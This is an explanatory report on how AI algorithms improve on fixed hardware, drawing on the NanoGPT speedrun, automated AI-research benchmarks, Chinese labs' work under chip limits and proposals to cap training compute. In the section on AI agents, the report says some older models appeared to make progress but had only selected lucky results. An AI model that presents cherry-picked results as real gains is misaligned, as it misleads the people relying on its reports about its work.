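Ho and Whitfill think that more analysis of old company data will achieve little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment would deal with the main problem in the company data, which is that successful companies can afford both more chips and better staff. They also suggest testing how well methods carry over from small runs to large ones, though they acknowledge that a test at frontier scale needs a frontier-sized budget. Their third proposal, to separate the effect of data from that of other improvements, resembles the September 2026 experiment that combined seven recipes with seven datasets.

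No company or university appears to have published a randomised trial of compute budgets with human researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the evidence they would like to see. Their version would give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, which they say would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI systems as the researchers. The cheapest option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

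However, doubling an input would reveal little about the ceiling. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by 1.41 at an elasticity of 1 and by 1.40 at an elasticity of 0.83. No survey or trial could detect that difference, even though only the lower elasticity implies a ceiling. With 100 times the researchers, the multipliers are 10 and 6. A useful trial would therefore have to vary the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of about 100, which is far more practical with AI agents than with people.

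Several groups tested AI agents on research tasks with limited compute in 2026, and the relationship between compute and results differed between tests. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The agents that used more GPU-hours didn't produce better models. The correlation between GPU-hours used and people's ratings of the models was −0.21, and the correlation with progress on benchmarks was −0.01. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000.

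*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for coding agents that tried to improve their scores over 40 experiments. Across 312 runs, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher than other runs with the same agent and model (correlation 0.55). Comparing runs this way removes differences in skill between agents, which may have hidden any benefit of compute in *RSI Arena*.

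Neither result shows what extra compute would have achieved, because the agents chose how much to use. An agent may continue for longer because its search is going well. In the second study, all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed their 40 experiments, so the agents had chosen methods that needed less compute rather than stopping early.

*RSIGym* (2026) is closer to what Ho and Whitfill proposed. It gives an agent a total budget, charges it for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops all paid work when the money runs out. Researchers can change the budget and keep everything else the same, so differences in the results would come from the budget. *TasteVal* (2026) keeps the budget fixed at 40 GPU-hours on a single H100 and compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. One AI system picks the experiments and a separate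 coding agent carries them out, so skill at choosing experiments can be measured separately from programming skill.

Combining the two designs would show whether better judgement can make up for having less compute. But an H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed performs only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 40 hours. A trial of that size could measure how well judgement replaces compute in small experiments. It would not settle whether small experiments are enough, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

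## What has been achieved on fixed hardware

Some public contests show how fast methods improve on fixed hardware, because all entrants use the same type of machine and work towards the same target. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers have competed since 2024 to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Under the rules of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants must use one machine with eight H100 chips to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-back text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They can't change the training text, and they must repeat the run often enough to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. They can change almost everything else, including the network design, the optimiser and the code.

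The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. It took 45 minutes on this machine. Jordan cut the time to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and switching to rotary encoding. The Muon optimiser, which was new at the time, cut it to 24.9 minutes. Several newer design choices, including a different activation function, together cut the record from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. FlexAttention, a software tool for calculating attention efficiently over long stretches of text, later cut it from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

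The table continues Jordan's log with later times from three other sources. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers the second half of 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the time for March 2026, and BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives the latest human record.

| Date | Record | Average speed-up per month since the previous row |
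|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.15x |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | 2.9x |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 min | 1.27x |
| July 2025 | about 3 min, after stricter timing rules | about 1x |
| About October 2025 | 2.33 min | about 1.08x |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | about 1.10x |
| June 2026 | 1.33 min | about 1.02x |

Progress has slowed, but unevenly. Contestants made training 15 times as fast in the first eight months. From February 2025 to June 2026, they made it only 2.3 times as fast, or about 1.8 times a year. The record barely moved in the first half of 2025, then fell quickly again. Recent improvements are small. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a submission that took 0.6 seconds off the record after dozens of failed experiments.

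The rapid early progress mostly reflects catching up with existing research. Karpathy's baseline followed a design from 2019, and contestants could begin by adding what other researchers had found since. METR sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up, by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7x, adapted ideas gave 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6x, or about 14% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Inventions became more common over time, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the rest.

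A pace of 15x in eight months is therefore a poor measure of how fast people discover new methods. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the contest's whole gain as the progress made between 2019 and 2026, which works out at 1.61x a year. This is close to the contest's pace of 1.8x a year since February 2025, when most of the catching up was over. Neither figure applies to a field without access to growing compute, because contestants kept borrowing from researchers at companies with far larger clusters, as when one late record drew on work by DeepSeek.

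### How much effort and compute the records took

METR (2026) later estimated that the records took roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in training speed, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this partly on two prolific contributors, who said they had spent about 24 hours on each of six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. The cost of each 1% gain seemed to stay about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. At that rate, doubling the speed again would take around 1,100 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work by one person.

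The evidence for a constant cost is thin. For most records, an AI model guessed the hours from the code and the discussion around it, and METR calls the conclusion very weak. The estimate also leaves out much of the time spent thinking. One contributor spent about 500 hours over a year mulling over ideas and discussing them, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. Including that time would roughly double the cost of his improvements. METR also doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. Before January 2025, when contestants were still copying known methods, each 1% improvement cost only about $200.

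Contestants spent little on compute. The two contributors each paid $3,000 to $4,000 for chips across all their records. That is about $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of labour. They mostly experimented on a single chip, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Compute takes up most of the research budget at AI companies but not in the speedrun, probably because the speedrun's target is so much smaller. A full run takes about 80 seconds on eight chips, which costs roughly 36 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. Contestants can therefore test every serious idea at full size and never have to predict the results of a large run from a small one. The speedrun is good evidence that people can keep improving an algorithm on fixed hardware when trials are this short and cheap, but it doesn't show how well they would do if each trial took a week.

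### Fewer operations or faster ones

Contestants can save time by doing fewer operations or by making the chips work faster. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record took and found that doing fewer operations explained nearly all of the gain. Everything else contributed only about 1.1x between 2024 and 2026.

The token counts in Jordan's log support this. By January 2025, training used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, while training time had fallen 15.3-fold. The rules keep the model at roughly the same size, so learning from fewer tokens is the main way to save operations.

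The 1.1x is the net result of gains and losses. One record came only from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library used for training, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. Other changes must have made the chips less efficient but saved enough operations to reduce the training time overall. Karpathy had also already optimised the baseline code, which left little room to make it faster. Better use of chips may have mattered more between 2019 and 2024.

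### Tuning to one small target

Some of the speedrun's speed-up comes from fitting the recipe to a single model size and a single loss, whereas developers write published recipes for general use. Gundlach's rate of 1.61x a year implies a 17-fold gain over six years. In the September 2026 experiment that crossed recipes with datasets, six years of progress in published recipes gave only 3.7x at similar training budgets. The two studies also scored their models differently, which may explain part of the gap.

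The speedrun also implies more progress than earlier experiments for the same years. Gundlach applies the speedrun's annual rate to 2019 to 2023 and calculates a 6.8-fold gain, compared with 2.85-fold from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. He suspects that some speedrun methods don't work in larger models and that contestants have over-optimised for the benchmark, though he also thinks the earlier experiments missed some improvements.

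Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale. His example is "logit softcapping", which limits how large the scores behind a model's predictions can get. One record came just from lowering that limit from 30 to 15.

### What carried over to larger models

To test whether the gains carry over to larger models, Jordan applied the October 2024 version of the method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as in the contest. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a 2.5-fold saving. The same version had made the small model about 3.6 times as fast to train, so roughly 70% of the gain carried over, measured on a logarithmic scale.

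Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the largest GPT-2 cost $672. In January 2026 he reported that nanochat, his newer training project, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, and that many of the recent improvements had come from the speedrun (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). The ninefold saving also reflects different data and a different test, so we can't attribute all of it to the speedrun.

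The contest's most successful product is Muon, an optimiser. After each batch of text, an optimiser calculates a change, G, for every matrix of parameters. G can be written as USVᵀ, where S contains the sizes of the change in different directions. Typically, the change is much larger in a few directions than in the others. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, so the model changes by a similar amount in every direction.

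Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead divides G by its overall size to get a matrix X, and then applies the following step five times:

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

With a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, this quickly brings the sizes to between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan reports that Muon needs about a third less training data than the usual optimiser and adds less than 2% to the running time.

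Jordan and his colleagues worked out many of Muon's details in an even smaller contest, to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to METR, the developers of the large language model GLM-4.5 have also used Muon, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2. Experiments that took minutes therefore led to a method for frontier-scale models, although Wen and colleagues found that its advantage may shrink as models grow.

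### The 700-fold figure

Cunningham and colleagues give a much larger figure for the same task. They write that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do beyond predicting text and how the gains depend on scale.

The number appears to come from Whitfill, one of the paper's authors. METR cites his estimate of a 707-fold speed-up "on fixed hardware", so none of it should come from better chips. But only the contest's 31-fold speed-up, up to March 2026, was measured on the same hardware throughout. The remaining factor of about 23 covers the years between GPT-2's release and Karpathy's reproduction.

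Two of Gundlach's estimates could account for the remaining factor. He thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, many of them repeats, while Karpathy needed fewer than 10 billion to match its smallest version, which gives a factor of 10. Gundlach attributes another 2.25x to better use of the chips, based on the cost of the largest version. Multiplied together, these give 22.5, almost exactly what is missing.

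This part is much less certain than the rest. OpenAI never disclosed how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and Gundlach thinks his assumption of ten passes could easily be three times too high or too low, so the total could be anywhere from about 230 to 2,100. Much of the saving also came from using data more sensibly, since OpenAI could have trained on more text and repeated it less.

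Karpathy's cost figures are sometimes quoted in the same way, but they include hardware improvements. He estimates that training the largest GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 (32 chips for a week at $8 an hour each), so his later cost of $73 is a 600-fold reduction. Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about 11 times as many operations per second in 2024 as in 2019, but he uses the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, and the chip is about half as fast with the more precise 16-bit numbers. At 16-bit precision and the $3 an hour implied by Karpathy's figures, the hardware gain is about 6x. A hardware gain of 6x to 11x explains around 30% to 40% of the saving on a logarithmic scale, and better methods and data explain the remaining factor of roughly 55 to 95.

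Even a speed-up on fixed hardware can depend on earlier progress in chips. One speedrun record used 8-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which saves time because the H100 has circuits designed for them, which chips in 2019 lacked. Developers with a fixed stock of H100s would keep this benefit but would get no new chip features to exploit.

### AI systems on fixed machines

Researchers have also used the speedrun to test how well AI systems can improve algorithms. The easiest version of this test is to reproduce improvements that people have already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) has 19 tasks, each of which gives an AI agent one record and requires it to reproduce the next. Across 6,840 runs, even the best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up that people had achieved, according to a summary of the paper. The benchmark measured whether 2025 models could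 turn known ideas into working code, and newer models are much better programmers.

By April 2026, the official list credited four records to AI systems, each with a human partner. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow or moderate improvements, like many recent human ones. One system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. Nobody disclosed how much compute the systems had used or how many attempts had failed.

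METR then tested six models as agents, starting each from the March 2026 record. Each had four machines with eight H100s apiece and up to $10,000 for chips and the agent's running costs. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but repeated runs showed that they had only selected lucky results.

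METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human researchers would achieve as much as the agent, and above which they would achieve more. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Both figures depend on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If a 1% gain cost people $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizons would rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

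For most agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of costs, whereas the human contributors had spent far more on labour than on chips. METR attributes the high share partly to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and little reason to use them sparingly. It expects a more efficient set-up to lower the cost but not to produce much larger gains. The agents mainly adjusted settings. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the speed-up they found, because some of their changes worked only for this exact target.

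In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect found the same reliance on compute in a version of the contest where contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Two agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents did well at combining and tuning recently published methods, and they needed about 100 human interventions, mostly checks on what they were doing.

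A larger experiment later in 2026 suggests that better AI models make more progress on the same hardware. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked without internet access on eight H200s each. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the best human submission took 2,600. After 24 hours, the best run by GPT-5.5 had saved 56 steps and the best by Claude Fable 5 had saved 280. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 also led when compared with the other models after the same number of experiments, so running more experiments doesn't fully explain their lead.

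Prime Intellect attributes the gap to how the models handled evidence. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky run or a crash they had caused. Stronger ones repeated borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. This is some of the most direct evidence that research skill can replace experiments, at least when each experiment is small. But results varied a lot between runs of the same model, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

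Fable 5's progress also slowed sharply. It saved 280 steps on the first day and needed almost eight more days to save another 284. It finished at 2,726 steps, still worse than the human result.

*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from the company Recursive, claims the best results so far on three benchmarks for a system that proposes ideas, tests them and chooses the next experiment. One benchmark is the speedrun, which measures how quickly a model can be trained to a fixed loss. According to BestHub, the system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. Another comes from Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code for a small model and tests each version within a fixed time. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Recursive's system reached 0.9109, compared with 0.9372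 for the best community entry. Neither benchmark limits how many trials the agent can run in total.

Anthropic has reported much larger gains on an internal task where its models speed up the training code for a small language model. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. Prime Intellect notes that this task runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Anthropic assessed its own models, and the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. Within months of the 52x result, METR's agents gained only 1% to 1.5% on code that people had been optimising for two years. The rise from 3x to 52x shows that AI systems became much better at this kind of engineering, but it doesn't mean AI algorithms improved 52-fold.

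### Solvers and chess engines

Other fields have a longer record of running old and new programs on the same computer. Mixed-integer solvers find the best solution to problems such as scheduling flights, where some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that make such solvers, compared successive versions of the CPLEX solver. He found that it became about 29,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007, or about 1.9x a year, with no change in hardware. The largest jump, about tenfold, came in 1998, when developers added a backlog of mathematical ideas that researchers had published years earlier.

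In a later comparison, published in 2022, Thorsten Koch and colleagues reported slower progress. Better algorithms had made mixed-integer solvers about 50 times as fast between 2001 and 2020, or roughly 1.2x a year, while hardware had become about 20 times as fast. For linear problems, which have no whole-number restriction, better algorithms had made solvers only about 9 times as fast. These averages understate the progress, because new solvers can handle many problems that the old ones can't solve in a reasonable time.

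As in the speedrun, solver gains were rapid while developers worked through existing ideas, and continued more slowly once fewer of those ideas remained. The solver studies used different problems and programs, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

Satisfiability solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions, have also improved greatly. In 2020, Johannes Fichte and colleagues compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. In chess, *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 analysis, estimated that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 1994 desktop computer, could match Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

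However, the developers of these programs had better computers every year. Stockfish's developers test a proposed change by having the old and new versions play each other in thousands of games on volunteers' computers, and since 2020 the program has used a neural network trained on a huge number of positions. Solver developers run each new version on large collections of test problems, and faster machines let them do this more often. The modern programs would have run well on old hardware, but developers limited to that hardware might have taken much longer to write them.

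## What developers with less compute have achieved

Chinese AI companies have built their models with much less compute than their American rivals. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and chips made in China are slower. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The Chinese companies' results give some idea of how algorithms improve when chips are scarce, but the companies kept adding chips and could learn from competitors that had more.

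### How DeepSeek worked around its chips

DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, is the best-known example. Its 2024 V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, which saves memory when a model generates text, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users. In an ordinary Transformer, many "attention heads" look up earlier tokens in parallel, and each head stores two lists of numbers for every token. DeepSeek's method stores one compressed list for all the heads and reconstructs each head's lists from it when needed. With 128 heads and 128 numbers per list, an ordinary layer would store 32,768 numbers per token, while a compressed list might have about 600.

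For V3, released later that year, DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. As Ryan Cunningham (2026) explains in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, these take half as many bits as the usual format. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. This helped because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. V3.2, released in late 2025, added sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts.

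DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also saves memory and compute by comparing a model's answers with each other instead of training a second model to predict their scores.

Some of these methods, such as training with 8-bit numbers, speed up training by letting chips do more operations per second. They don't reduce the number of operations, so compute-equivalent gain measures only part of what DeepSeek achieved.

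Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had similar problems with LongCat 2.0, which it says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Memory was the main bottleneck. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion per token, and Meituan developed a new way to divide the model's large table of token patterns among the chips. Ryan Cunningham estimates that training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. He finds Meituan's account plausible but ranks the model well below the leading ones.

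Working around weak hardware also takes research time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek struggled to train a model on Huawei chips even with Huawei's engineers on site.

### What the $5.6 million figure leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took nearly 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or roughly 57 days, and cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out that this cost covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments.

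Ryan Cunningham thinks the final training run of a large Chinese model may account for 20% or less of the compute needed to develop it. At Z.ai, final runs took about 12% of spending on research compute. If the final run's share at DeepSeek was between 12% and 20%, developing V3 took roughly $28 million to $46 million of compute. This range is a guess based on other projects, but even the higher figure is less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

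DeepSeek has since had access to many more chips than it used for V3's final training run. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*. Running all year, that many chips could complete about 60 training runs the size of V3's, although DeepSeek also needs them to serve users.

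### What Chinese developers say about compute

Liang's comments come from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting in May 2026. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and Bloomberg hadn't verified it when Fan and Li (2026) wrote *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

According to EFE, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said compute was the biggest gap between China and the US and led to the differences in talent and models. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the lag as 6 to 18 months.

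Liang also said that a model with 800 billion active parameters would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, OKDIARIO reports. DeepSeek-R1, the company's 2025 reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters, so training the larger model on the same number of tokens would take about 22 times as much compute.

But Liang doesn't think all research needs many chips. He says exploratory research "needs very few, and what it needs is ideas", as translated in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He was talking partly about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, and admitted that nobody had yet found a method that works. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek's researchers spend about half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available.

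Liang said DeepSeek was short of high-quality labelled data mainly because American companies had started earlier, and that neither more money nor more chips would help it catch up faster. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling.

These comments suggest that compute limits what DeepSeek can train more than what its researchers can think of. But Liang was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to blame the gap on something money could fix. Other Chinese developers have also been pessimistic. Tang Jie of Z.ai, whom Epoch AI quoted in April 2026, said the gap with the US might be widening.

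### How far behind are open-weight models?

Many of the strongest models from Chinese companies are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months.

The lag depends on how it is measured. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, closed models would take about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly. One analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found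 that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Even so, these models perform well for the compute used to train them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, which leave out experimental compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
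| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 16 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute. DeepSeek then gained 4 points in six months while its training compute rose by about 5%. The uncertainty ranges of the two DeepSeek scores overlap, so the exact gain is unclear. But the comparison with GPT-4 is strong evidence that better methods and data can raise scores a lot without larger training runs.

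### Why the lag doesn't measure algorithmic skill

A four-month delay explains only a small part of the compute that these companies save. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, it falls only about 2.2-fold in four months. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and used about one-sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, though it also scored 3.5 points lower. Chinese developers may have better methods, but other explanations are possible.

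One method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on narrow ones. It also notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of R1's training compute. This excludes the compute used to pre-train the smaller model and to generate the tokens.

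The savings from distillation have limits. On AIME, a mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 28.9%.

Chinese developers also use ideas that other researchers have already tested. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. He suspects that even this overstates its share, because companies tend to cite their own work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) credits China's practice of publishing models with helping its companies stay close to the frontier despite limited compute.

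Just knowing that something is possible can also reduce the number of experiments a developer needs. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. However, Epoch AI doubts that copying helps companies with little compute overcome a tenfold gap, because richer companies can copy published methods too.

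Finally, Chinese developers' compute was growing. Ryan Cunningham estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly six times as much as DeepSeek-R1, though he had to guess how much data Moonshot AI used. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first funding round and wants more money partly to expand its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that one large Huawei data centre will grow from the equivalent of 81,000 H100s to 141,000 by early 2028.

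A steady lag may therefore mean only that compute grew at a similar rate in both groups. Epoch AI tentatively favours this explanation. DeepSeek's record shows what a capable team can do with less compute than its rivals, but not how long the team would keep improving if neither it nor its rivals could add chips.

### A proposal to cap training runs and research

Some researchers want governments to stop AI companies from training larger models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a pact led by the US and China. They fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction, and want to delay such AI until researchers know how to make it safe.

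The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also have set a worldwide limit.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better general-purpose algorithms. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap on compute would allow increasingly capable models. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

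The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a cap would stop working. The next table compares three constant annual rates: 1.57x from the September 2026 experiment with small models, 3x from the proposal, and 10x, which is Ho's guess.

| Capability to reach | Reduction in compute needed | At 1.57x a year | At 3x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's, within the cap | 4x | 3.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
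| GPT-5's, within the cap | 66x | 9.3 years | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| That of a 10²⁴ FLOP run today, on 16 H100s in one year | 8x | 4.6 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

The last row assumes that the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed. At the threefold rate, a group of chips small enough to stay outside monitored facilities could train a model within two years that today would need the largest permitted training run. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous too.

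### Does scale-dependence make a cap more effective?

Forethought argues that the threefold rate is too high for a world where training runs are capped, because part of the measured progress depended on growing training runs. If future improvements also depend on growing runs, a cap would stay effective for longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the threefold rate could also be too low. In a separate analysis of catch-up progress, Scher found that the compute needed to reach a known capability fell by a median of 16x a year. That figure includes help from existing models. The proposed agreement would leave those models in use, so developers might catch up with known capabilities quickly even if they discovered few new methods.

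Improvements that depend on scale can still be large at the cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times as large as the 2023 budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total gain of 3,360x. A successor to the Transformer could already have a huge advantage at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give the risk of such a sudden jump as a separate reason to restrict research, and Forethought's argument does little to weaken that reason.

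Forethought also considers the opposite policy, in which governments let training runs grow but try to slow algorithmic research. It cites *AI 2040*, a proposal in which the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought thinks good methods would be harder to overlook in such large runs. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, and researchers would still easily notice the improvement. Larger runs could also make new kinds of improvement possible.

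Someone would still have to try the new method in a large enough run to see its advantage, and that might never happen if inspectors allowed only approved methods in large facilities. Growing compute would therefore weaken a ban on publishing or discussing research more than it would weaken strict control over what people run on large clusters.

### Would scarcity change what researchers look for?

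Past rates of progress may be a poor guide to progress under compute caps because researchers would change their goals. Barnett, who also co-wrote the proposed agreement, thinks strict caps could shift research towards methods that take less compute to develop and work best in small training runs. This could make progress at small scales faster than it was when most of the money and talent went into large runs.

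DeepSeek and Meituan both designed their models around the limits of their chips, which supports this view up to a point. Epoch AI says developers with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, because a failed experiment costs them much less than it would in a huge training run. But it doesn't expect them to discover new methods faster than companies with more compute, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more.

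Which methods help also depends on the kind of limit. When chips are scarce, developers gain from 8-bit numbers and faster connections, but neither would let them do more under a cap that counts operations. Under such a cap, they would look for ways to make models learn more from each operation, or move work to inference, which a cap on training doesn't count. Scher and colleagues regard innovations that make much better use of inference as a major risk to the agreement they propose.

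## What progress on fixed hardware would look like

If the stock of AI chips and the number of researchers stayed at today's levels, algorithms might reach a limit and stop improving. Progress might instead drop once to a lower rate and continue steadily, or slow down a little more every year. Forecasts rely on simple models and on data from years when compute was growing.

### Ceilings, drops and gradual slowdowns

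Some parts of AI development have a hard ceiling, a level of efficiency that no further research can exceed. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code running at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

Nobody knows how far AI as a whole could improve on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect a physical limit on what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but see no reason for it to be just above human ability. They note that training the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while a person grows up. If people can learn with so much less computation, AI algorithms probably have a lot of room to improve.

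The production functions discussed earlier also have ceilings when compute and labour are complements, but these ceilings limit the speed of research. Algorithms could keep improving at that speed for a long time.

If part of today's measured progress comes from growing training runs, that part would disappear when runs stopped growing, and the rest would continue at a lower rate. Forethought's doubling times of 7 months with growing budgets and 13 months at a constant budget are an example of such a one-off drop. Progress would stay at the lower rate only if new improvements did not get harder to find, or if something else, such as the number of researchers, kept growing.

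If improvements do get harder to find and nothing else grows, the rate of progress falls year after year.

### A growth model with constant inputs

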